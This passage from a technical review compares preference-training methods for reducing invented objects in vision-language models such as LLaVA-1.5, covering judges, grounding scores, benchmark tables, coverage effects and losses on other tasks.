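The high agreement is surprising, because Shi and colleagues found that newer judges were much better than Qwen2.5-VL-72B at locating LLaVA's errors. Picking the extremes of eight answers may be easier than finding every wrong word. Agreement this high may also only mean that the other judges ordered the two selected answers the same way, rather than choosing the same two out of eight.

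All three judges are also much newer than LLaVA-1.5, so the result doesn't show that a weak judge would be good enough. The swap affected only the final choice, since the default judge still wrote the notes on the image. A run that picked the two answers at random would show how much the choice contributes.

### A score from the model's internal features

Liang and colleagues replaced the judge with a grounding score, which measures how much of an answer's content the model also detects in the image. They compute it from the model's internal vectors. A sparse autoencoder, a small additional network, breaks each vector into a few features from a large dictionary. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the dictionary has 20,480 features, and at most 64 are active for each token. Some features respond to recognizable things, such as zebras or hedging phrases.

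Liang and colleagues divide this dictionary into three parts. About 30% of the features can respond only to the image, 30% only to text, and 40% to both. Training encourages each shared feature to respond to the same content in either form, so that a zebra in a picture and the word "zebra" activate the same one. The score uses only the shared features:

$$\text{Ground} = \frac{|S_V \cap S_T|}{|S_T|}$$

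*S_T* is the set of shared features that the answer activates, and *S_V* is the set that the image activates. If answer A about the man and his dog activated 40 shared features and the photo activated 36 of them, A's score would be 0.9. The invented child should lower the score, because the photo shouldn't activate the features for a child. Hedges and stock phrases should mostly activate text-only features, which don't count toward the score.

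Liang and colleagues tested the grounding score and the judge directly on over 2,000 accurate captions, each paired with a copy in which one object was replaced by another that wasn't in the image. The grounding score picked the accurate caption 94.3% of the time when the replacement was random and 88.4% when it was an object that often appears in such scenes. The judge picked it 81.6% and 79.3% of the time. The captions in each pair had the same length and style, so those factors could not explain the difference. But the test covers only swapped objects, and the score may be worse at detecting a wrong colour or position.

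The score is a proportion, like RLAIF-V's share of rejected claims, so padding an answer with safe statements can improve it. A short answer like D can also score highly.

Liang and colleagues then trained three models, using either the judge's labels or the grounding score, on either the models' own samples or VLFeedback's answers from other models:

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Judge, other models' answers | Judge, own samples | Score, other models' answers | Score, own samples |
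|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | 35.6% | 32.7% | 28.7% | 17.2% | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, AMBER | 30.8% | 33.6% | 23.0% | 17.9% | 20.9% |
| InternVL3-8B, AMBER | 62.4% | 63.2% | 60.6% | 57.4% | 45.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Object HalBench | 52.7% | 43.7% | 42.3% | 18.7% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, Object HalBench | 50.7% | 41.3% | 37.0% | 26.7% | 25.3% |
| InternVL3-8B, Object HalBench | 27.0% | 30.3% | 29.3% | 21.0% | 19.3% |

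The grounding score beat the judge in every row, regardless of the answers' source. For each prompt, the program drew two answers at random and labelled the one with the higher score as preferred. Both methods used the same candidate answers, so the labels caused the difference.

It is less clear why the labels were better, but one test suggests that separating the features helped. Without the image-only and text-only parts of the dictionary, training LLaVA-1.5-7B on its own samples gave rates of 28.6% on AMBER and 42.3% on Object HalBench, almost identical to the judge's results. This fits the explanation that a good label has to ignore style.

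The judge compared with the grounding score may also have been weak. For VLFeedback, the judge's labels are GPT-4V's ratings from 2023. Labels from CLIP, which only measure how similar a text is to an image, did about as well, with rates of 30.4% on AMBER and 42.3% on Object HalBench. VLFeedback has no ratings for newly sampled answers, and Liang and colleagues don't name the model that judged those. Their results therefore can't show how the grounding score compares with the best current judges.

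The unnamed judge also complicates the comparison between the model's own samples and other models' answers. With the judge's labels, the model's own samples did better in all six rows, but the judge may have changed along with the answers. The gap for LLaVA-1.5-7B on Object HalBench is only four answers out of 300.

The grounding score works the same way for both sources, so it gives a fairer comparison. On this score, using a model's own samples gave much better results for InternVL3 on AMBER, but worse results for both LLaVA models.

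Length probably explains much of this reversal. In the VLFeedback pairs labelled for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two answers typically differed in length by 52%, and the preferred one was shorter in 76% of pairs. In pairs of the model's own samples, the answers typically differed by 14%, and the preferred one was shorter in 59%. The model trained on other models' answers learned to mention less, with coverage of 48.0% compared with 51.0% for the model trained on its own samples.

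But length doesn't explain the score's advantage over the judge. Liang and colleagues found 442 AMBER images for which two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, both trained on VLFeedback's answers, named exactly the same real objects. On these images, the hallucination rate was 31.7% for the version trained with the judge's labels and 15.8% for the version trained with the grounding score.

The judge's labels hardly helped InternVL3, the newest of the three models. With its own samples, the AMBER rate fell by less than two percentage points, while the Object HalBench rate rose from 27.0% to 29.3%. That rise amounts to only seven answers, but the rate on a separate MSCOCO sample also rose, from 34.4% to 37.4%. This may be because two random samples from a better model are often almost equally accurate, so small biases in the judge decide more of the labels. But the grounding score did help, so the samples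 must have differed in ways that better labels could capture.

### Whether the judge has to be stronger

A judge doesn't need to describe images better than the model it trains. On Object HalBench, the judge LLaVA-NeXT 34B invented objects in 12.6% of its descriptions, while LLaVA-1.5-7B did so in 10.5% after four rounds of training on the judge's verdicts. On MHumanEval, where people look for every type of error, the rates were 53.4% for the judge and 44.5% for the trained model. The judge only had to answer questions about single claims, which is easier than writing an accurate description.

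OmniLMM judged its own answers. Llama 3 8B still prepared the questions, but it had no access to the images, so OmniLMM made every judgement about what the images showed. OmniLMM's hallucination rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5% on Object HalBench and from 52.7% to 35.6% on MHumanEval. The MHumanEval reduction is about a third, the same as LLaVA-1.5-7B achieved with its larger judge.

The two trained models differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a stronger judge instead of self-judging. Yu and colleagues didn't report a run in which LLaVA-NeXT judged OmniLMM's answers, so a stronger judge might have lowered OmniLMM's rate even more. Both judges of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers were larger than LLaVA, and their results differed by more than 12 percentage points.

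"Stronger" can also mean several things, and benchmark accuracy is an unreliable guide to which model will make the better judge. Before any preference training, OmniLMM answered 86.5% of AMBER's yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 81.4% for LLaVA-NeXT. Those questions resemble the ones judges answer in RLAIF-V, yet OmniLMM was the worse judge. It also invented more objects in its own descriptions.

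The evidence on LLaVA judging itself is more mixed. Han and colleagues' self-consistency method greatly lowered its hallucination rate on AMBER, but in Chen, Yang and colleagues' test for OSCAR, LLaVA denied only about four in ten of the objects it had invented. A judge that misses many errors can still be useful if it rarely rejects true claims, because the pairs it labels will mostly be in the right order. However, training won't penalize errors that the model judges to be true every time.

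In AVES-DPO, the detectors and the Qwen3-VL models, which have about 30 billion parameters each, find the errors, and LLaVA only rewrites the answers. LLaVA is therefore not judging itself, although Lim and colleagues list the method's feedback as "Self". OSCAR also has outside help, from the dataset's object labels.

A small judge can also do well if it has the correct answer. Yu, Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL as a classifier on 8,400 answers labelled by DeepSeek-V3. It receives the image, the question, the correct answer and the model's answer. With this classifier as judge, the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5-13B on Object HalBench fell from 52.0% to 11.3%, although the judge was about half the size of the trained model. But such a judge needs a dataset with correct answers, while RLAIF-V and ViPSy can use any image.

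The grounding score comes from a frozen copy of LLaVA, the model being trained, and uses no stronger model, yet it produced better labels than the judge. This suggests that LLaVA's internal vectors often distinguish real objects from invented ones, even when its answers mention the invented ones.

### Chance and confounding

Most of these experiments trained each version only once, so small differences could come from the random seed. Nam and Jeong give an idea of how large this effect is. They ran ViPSy five times with each of several numbers of samples per prompt:

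| Samples per prompt | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7% ± 0.6 | 13.2% ± 1.7 |
| 8 | 3.7% ± 0.5 | 9.7% ± 1.5 |
| 16 | 3.3% ± 0.3 | 9.4% ± 0.4 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. The differences between ViPSy's three judges are well within this range, but those between LLaVA's own answers and stronger models' answers are far outside it. Results for other methods may vary more, because chance can move a rate near 30% further than one near 4%.

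Repeating the runs would not remove the other differences between a model's own answers and answers from elsewhere. Another model's answer differs in wording and usually also in length, the details it includes and the kinds of mistakes it makes. The ViPSy experiment changes all of these at once. Yu, Xu and colleagues kept the rejected answers fixed, but their preferred answers still differed in both wording and content.

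A team could separate the two by having another model reword LLaVA's own samples, without changing their claims or length, and training on both versions. If the reworded pairs worked much worse, the main advantage of using LLaVA's own samples would be their familiar wording. If they worked equally well, the advantage would have to come from the content, such as rejecting mistakes that LLaVA actually makes.

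## Hallucination rates before and after full training, and what is lost

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the full pipelines that rank the model's own answers lower the share of answers with an invented object by 80% to 92%. People who check the answers for every kind of error find a reduction of only about a third. Some trained models also mention less of the image or do worse on other visual tasks, but these losses vary widely by method.

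### Invented objects in LLaVA-1.5's answers

In June 2026, Nam and Jeong compared their method, ViPSy, with a range of published ones. The last two columns show the share of answers with an invented object:

| Method | Source of the pairs | Judge ranks own samples | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 51.3% | 36.8% |
| HA-DPO | GPT-4 corrects faulty descriptions | No | 39.0% | 30.9% |
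| POVID | Inserted errors and distorted images | No | 31.6% | 28.7% |
| TPR | Best and worst parts of the model's own answers, recombined | Partly | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| RLAIF-V | Own answers, checked claim by claim | Yes | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| OPA-DPO | GPT-4V corrects answers, and the model imitates them before DPO | No | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| SENTINEL | Own sentences, checked by object detectors | No | 5.3% | 13.6% |
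| ViPSy | Best and worst of eight own answers, written with notes on the image | Yes | 4.0% | 9.6% |

Training reduced hallucinations far more than changing how the model picks its tokens. OPERA, the best of three methods of the latter kind, still had hallucination rates of 42.0% on Object HalBench and 27.7% on AMBER.

The methods in the five lowest rows all start from the trained model's own text, although OPA-DPO has GPT-4V edit it. A low hallucination rate doesn't require ranking with a judge, since SENTINEL used object detectors and did better than RLAIF-V. Detectors suit these benchmarks particularly well because both count only objects.

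The order of the best methods is uncertain. The Object HalBench rates are consistent with a test of 300 descriptions, in which case ViPSy and SENTINEL differ by four answers. On AMBER they differ by about 40 images, which is too many to come from the choice of test images alone. But ViPSy's AMBER rate also varies between training runs, and the table shows only one run of each method.

Results also depend on who runs the test. *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced TPR, in which LLaVA-NeXT 34B scores small parts of LLaVA's answers. LLaVA then writes one answer from the best-scoring parts and another from the worst. The paper reports 4.0% on Object HalBench, or 3.4% when the errors in the rejected answers become harder to spot during training. Either figure would put TPR level with ViPSy, but Nam and Jeong measured 11.0%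 for TPR. They measured 8.6% for OPA-DPO, which is lower than the 13.0% Yang and colleagues found in their own tests.

With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, ViPSy's lead over rewriting nearly disappears on AMBER. ViPSy lowered the hallucination rate from 28.1% to 9.2%, and OPA-DPO, the rewriting method, lowered it to 9.4%, a difference of about two images. On Object HalBench, ViPSy reached 2.6% and OPA-DPO 6.0%.

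Training on the public data without the rest of the pipeline will probably reduce hallucinations less. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025), plain DPO on the released RLAIF-V dataset gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a hallucination rate of 19.1% on Object HalBench, compared with 8.5% for the full RLAIF-V pipeline. The full pipeline collects new answers in each of its four rounds, which probably explains much of the difference, though the training settings may also differ.

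### Smaller gains on newer models

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and invents objects in about half of its detailed descriptions. Nam and Jeong also applied ViPSy to four models from 2024 and 2025, each trained on its own answers:

| Model | Object HalBench, before | Object HalBench, after | AMBER, before | AMBER, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.0% | 7.6% | 26.4% | 23.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 11.6% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 7.8% |
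| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.3% | 7.3% | 24.6% | 17.3% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.6% | 5.0% | 38.8% | 29.4% |

Every hallucination rate fell, but on Object HalBench the drops were between two and six answers out of 300. Only the drops on AMBER for InternVL3.5 and Kimi-VL were clearly larger than chance would explain, with 73 and 94 fewer faulty descriptions out of 1,004.

These models already make few of the mistakes that Object HalBench can detect. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, also has a smaller advantage over them than over LLaVA-1.5, because it is a larger version of one of the four models and is older than InternVL3.5. Liang and colleagues similarly found that training InternVL3-8B on a judge's labels hardly changed its hallucination rates.

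The four models made these gains with little or no loss in other abilities. Their scores on general visual questions mostly rose by one to three percentage points, and the largest fall was 0.3 points.

### What people find in the answers

For RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues had people check answers to the 146 MHumanEval prompts for errors of any kind. In the rows marked "best of", the trained model wrote several answers to each prompt and a program kept the highest-scoring one.

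| Model | Invented objects, Object HalBench | Any error, human check |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before training | 54.5% | 67.1% |
| After RLAIF-V | 10.5% | 44.5% |
| After RLAIF-V, best of 32 | 6.8% | 39.7% |
| OmniLMM 12B, before training | 19.4% | 52.7% |
| After RLAIF-V, judging itself | 4.5% | 35.6% |
| After RLAIF-V, best of 16 | 4.5% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4V | 13.6% | 45.9% |

The number of answers with any error fell from 98 to 65 (34%) for LLaVA and from 77 to 52 (32%) for OmniLMM. Both changes are much larger than chance would produce, even on a test this small. But invented objects fell far more, by 81% for LLaVA and 77% for OmniLMM.

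The score in the "best of" rows is DPO's implicit reward. Yu and colleagues divide it by the number of tokens, because the plain sum favours short answers. In one test with 64 answers per prompt, the answers chosen by the plain sum were 7.7 words shorter than average, while those chosen by the corrected score were 3.9 words longer. Choosing by the corrected score removed another seven faulty answers for LLaVA and nine for OmniLMM, but the model has to write 16 or 32 answers for every one that a user sees.

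A lower rate of invented objects does not always mean that people find fewer errors. In the same comparison, RLHF-V's model invented objects in 12.2% of its descriptions and HA-DPO's model in 39.9%, but people found errors in 55.5% of RLHF-V's answers and 53.4% of HA-DPO's.

A simple calculation shows how the object rate can fall so much faster than the overall rate. Suppose half of a model's answers contain an invented object and, independently, 40% contain some other error. The share with at least one error is

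$$1 - (1 - 0.5)(1 - 0.4) = 70\%$$

If training lowers the share of answers with an invented object to 10% and doesn't change the rate of other errors, the share of answers with any error is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6, or 46%. Answers with invented objects have then fallen by 80% and faulty answers overall by 34%, almost exactly as in LLaVA's results. The human figures are therefore compatible with training that removes invented objects and does little about wrong colours, wrong positions or misread signs.

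They don't prove this, because Yu and colleagues recorded only whether an answer contained a hallucination, not its type or severity. The prompts also differ. MHumanEval contains 50 description requests from Object HalBench and the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench, so about two-thirds of its prompts aren't requests to describe a picture.

The overlap with MMHal-Bench allows a rough check. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 61 of LLaVA's 96 MMHal-Bench answers before training and 31 afterwards. If people agreed with GPT-4 on those answers, the other errors they found must be in the descriptions. In that case, 37 of the 50 descriptions would have been faulty before training and 34 afterwards, although only about five would contain an invented object. For OmniLMM, the same subtraction gives 42 faulty descriptions before training and 21 afterwards.

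GPT-4's counts are probably unreliable, since it grades these answers without the image and may be lenient towards hedged ones. By its counts, RLAIF-V halves one model's faulty descriptions and hardly changes the other's, which would be odd.

There is some evidence on which abilities improved. Yu and colleagues built another test, RefoMB, with 360 questions about 120 images. GPT-4 compares each answer with GPT-4V's and decides which is more trustworthy, using a human-checked description of the image that averages 706 words. People agreed with 96 of 100 of its verdicts, compared with 85 of 100 for MMHal-Bench. The table shows win rates against GPT-4V on the larger part of the test, where 50% means equally trustworthy:

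| Type of question | Questions | LLaVA, before | LLaVA, after | OmniLMM, before | OmniLMM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details of objects | 61 | 50.0% | 59.8% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| Overall scene | 50 | 31.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 55.0% |
| Reasoning about relations | 38 | 36.8% | 39.5% | 35.5% | 56.6% |
| Reasoning about attributes | 32 | 42.2% | 35.9% | 48.4% | 55.7% |
| Text and formulas | 28 | 33.9% | 37.5% | 33.9% | 32.1% |
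| All types | 261 | 36.8% | 44.4% | 45.4% | 54.8% |

Both models improved on details of objects, but neither clearly improved at reading text, perhaps because a model's samples often share the same misreading. The results for relations and attributes differ between the models, but much of that difference may be chance because there are so few questions of each type.

HSA-DPO, which trains on rewritten answers, shows a similar pattern. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, it improved most on whether objects exist and how many there are, and only a little on relations and actions. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their training pairs contained few errors about relations and actions, and that such errors are also harder to correct.

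### How shorter or vaguer answers lower the rate

A model can lower its hallucination rate by describing less. If answer A about the man and his dog stopped after three sentences, it would leave out the child, but also the path and the tree. Omitting the colours of the coat and the dog would remove both errors in answer B.

The effect of omitting objects is easy to estimate. Suppose an answer mentions *k* objects and each has the same probability *p* of being invented. The hallucination rate is then *h* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If the model starts to mention fewer objects but is no more accurate about them, *k* shrinks roughly in proportion to coverage. With *c* for coverage before training and *c′* for coverage afterwards, the expected new rate is

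$$h' = 1 - (1 - h)^{c'/c}$$

The table compares this estimate with the measured AMBER rates. The model is LLaVA-1.5-7B, except that HSA-DPO may have used the 13B version:

| Training | Coverage, before | Coverage, after | Rate, before | Expected from coverage alone | Rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | 51.0% | 33.6% | 36.4% | 25.8% | 19.7% |
| AVES-DPO | 50.5% | 40.8% | 32.5% | 27.2% | 12.6% |
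| HSA-DPO | 51.0% | 47.3% | 36.4% | 34.3% | 13.4% |
| Plain DPO on the HSA-DPO pairs | 51.7% | 49.9% | 35.9% | 34.9% | 25.2% |
| Self-consistency | 51.0% | 50.2% | 36.4% | 35.9% | 10.3% |
| Plain DPO on VLFeedback | 51.0% | 55.1% | 36.4% | 38.7% | 34.5% |

The figures for HA-DPO and VLFeedback come from *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026). The model trained with HA-DPO mentioned a third fewer of the objects in the images, which alone could explain about 60% of its improvement. The share of its object mentions that were invented fell only slightly, from 7.8% to 7.2%. Nam and Jeong measured a rate of 30.9% for HA-DPO, perhaps because the model gave longer answers in their test.

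For HSA-DPO and self-consistency, lower coverage explains less than a tenth of the improvement. If HSA-DPO used the 13B model, its coverage fell by 5.1 points rather than the 3.7 shown in the table, because Qiu and colleagues report 52.4% coverage for that model before training.

The VLFeedback row shows the opposite effect. The hallucination rate fell by only two points, but the model also mentioned more of each image. If its accuracy had stayed the same, the rate would have risen to 38.7%.

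The estimate assumes that the model drops objects at random. If it dropped its most doubtful objects first, omission alone would lower its rate further. That wouldn't mean the model recognizes objects more accurately, though readers may still welcome the omissions. The models Alqahtani and colleagues trained all lost between 1.3 and 2.1 points of coverage, and the researchers call for comparing outputs image by image to separate removed hallucinations from omitted facts.

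One way to compare the models at equal coverage is to use only images for which both name the same real objects, as Liang and colleagues did. Another is to ask the untrained model for answers of several lengths and record its coverage and hallucination rate at each. The trained model has become more accurate only if its rate is lower than the untrained model's at the same coverage. This control matters because a small change in the prompt can greatly change both answer length and hallucination rate, as Li and colleagues found.

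Comparing models at equal coverage would still not show whether one gives vaguer answers. Coverage counts only objects, so a model can stop mentioning colours and positions without lowering its score. Detecting this change would require counting the correct claims in each answer, including those about attributes and relations.

Nam and Jeong don't report coverage in their AMBER results, so we can't tell how much of ViPSy's low hallucination rate comes from leaving objects out. Random omission can't be the main cause, because the share of LLaVA's object mentions that were invented fell from 7.9% to 1.8%. But the model may now mention only the most obvious objects.

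### Losses on other tasks

Training on descriptions can also change how a model answers other questions. Nam and Jeong tested this on three more benchmarks. HallusionBench has 1,129 yes-or-no questions about charts, maps, optical illusions and other images. CV-Bench has 2,638 questions about counts, positions and depth, and MMStar has 1,500 questions that can't be answered without the image.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | HallusionBench | CV-Bench | MMStar |
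|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% | 61.9% | 33.4% |
| RLAIF-V | 35.1% | 42.4% | 34.0% |
| OPA-DPO | 47.9% | 59.5% | 32.8% |
| SENTINEL | 47.6% | 61.9% | 33.6% |
| ViPSy without the notes | 47.1% | 64.6% | 34.3% |
| ViPSy | 48.1% | 64.4% | 35.4% |

RLAIF-V's losses on HallusionBench and CV-Bench are far too large to be chance. They seem to conflict with Yu and colleagues' conclusion in the original paper that their method doesn't sacrifice performance on other tasks. Their evidence was MMStar, where the trained model's score rose from 33.3% to 35.4%. He and colleagues also found a small rise on MMStar, from 30.3% to 31.8%. All three evaluations agree about MMStar, and the disagreement comes from benchmarks that Yu and colleagues didn't use.

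A score of 35.1% on yes-or-no questions is hard to interpret, because random guessing would score 50%. The model may have a strong bias towards one answer, or it may reply in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognize. LLaVA-RLHF, a model trained on human preferences, had a similar collapse in the same evaluation, scoring 27.8% on CV-Bench. RLAIF-V's model can still answer simple yes-or-no questions, since its accuracy on those in AMBER rose from 73.5% to 76.8%. Reading a sample of its HallusionBench answers would probably show what caused the low score.

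Whatever their cause, these losses don't seem to be an inevitable result of ranking a model's own samples. ViPSy without its notes is a plain version of that approach, and it matched or beat the untrained model on all three benchmarks. One difference is that RLAIF-V passes over its data four times in each of four rounds, while ViPSy makes a single pass over 7,000 pairs.

POPE, which asks whether an object is in the image, shows little or no benefit from most of this training. The figures below are F1 on its adversarial questions:

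| Source of the figures | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | RLAIF-V | 84.5 | 81.2 |
| He and colleagues | TPR, with harder errors over time | 84.5 | 84.2 |
| Xiao and colleagues | HSA-DPO | 84.5 | 84.9 |
| Alqahtani and colleagues | Plain DPO on the HSA-DPO pairs | 84.2 | 83.9 |

In Alqahtani and colleagues' tests, plain DPO training slightly increased the share of the model's "yes, this object is present" answers that were correct, from 89.9% to 90.6%. But the share of present objects that it confirmed fell from 79.1% to 78.1%. The model answered yes slightly less often and was no better at telling present objects from absent ones. A model less inclined to report objects would also invent fewer of them in its descriptions.

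Losses can be much larger with other kinds of pairs. Qiu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B after DPO on 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers either had errors inserted or came from prompts that weakened the image's influence. They also trained it on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback. GQA and SEED-Bench test general visual understanding with fixed-answer questions, while LLaVA-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade open-ended answers.

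| LLaVA-1.5-7B | GQA | SEED-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | Hallucination rate, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.0 | 66.1 | 63.8 | 36.4% |
| DPO, inserted errors and weakened images | 45.3 | 57.8 | 70.5 | 35.7% |
| The same pairs, weighted by difficulty | 59.8 | 64.8 | 75.4 | 28.0% |
| DPO, VLFeedback | 59.8 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 34.5% |
| The same pairs, weighted by difficulty | 60.3 | 65.0 | 73.0 | 29.7% |

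Training on either dataset made the model better at open-ended answers and worse at questions with a fixed answer. Some of the loss may come from a change in style, since a wordy answer can be correct and still not match the expected one.

Qiu and colleagues blame pairs that are too easy to tell apart. DPO can keep widening the gap between the two answers in such a pair without teaching the model anything about subtle errors. Their remedy, DA-DPO, estimates how easy each pair is from how far the preferred answer exceeds the rejected one in CLIP's image-match score and in probability under LLaVA. It then multiplies β by a number between 1 for the hardest pairs and 2 for the easiest, so training on easy pairs levels off sooner.

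This recovered most of the lost ability and also lowered the hallucination rate. Deleting the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of the pairs worked less well, leaving SEED-Bench scores between 50 and 53. The method might also help with ranked samples, but those pairs are usually harder already because the same model wrote both answers.

### Use in a released model

At least one released model uses this kind of training. The technical report *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose final training stage keeps RLAIF-V's sampling, claim-by-claim checks and DPO. The developers extended the method to video, where they consider hallucination especially common. They also used the claim checks earlier in training to filter examples of long step-by-step reasoning.

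In their account of this stage, the developers call it particularly effective and say that answer quality and fluency didn't suffer, but they don't give hallucination rates from before and after it. They also don't name the judge or give the number of pairs. They did test the finished model on Object HalBench, MMHal-Bench and HallusionBench, but those scores reflect all of its training, including reinforcement learning with several other rewards. Measuring the effect of ranking the model's own answers would take a second version of the model, trained the same way but without the RLAIF-V stage.
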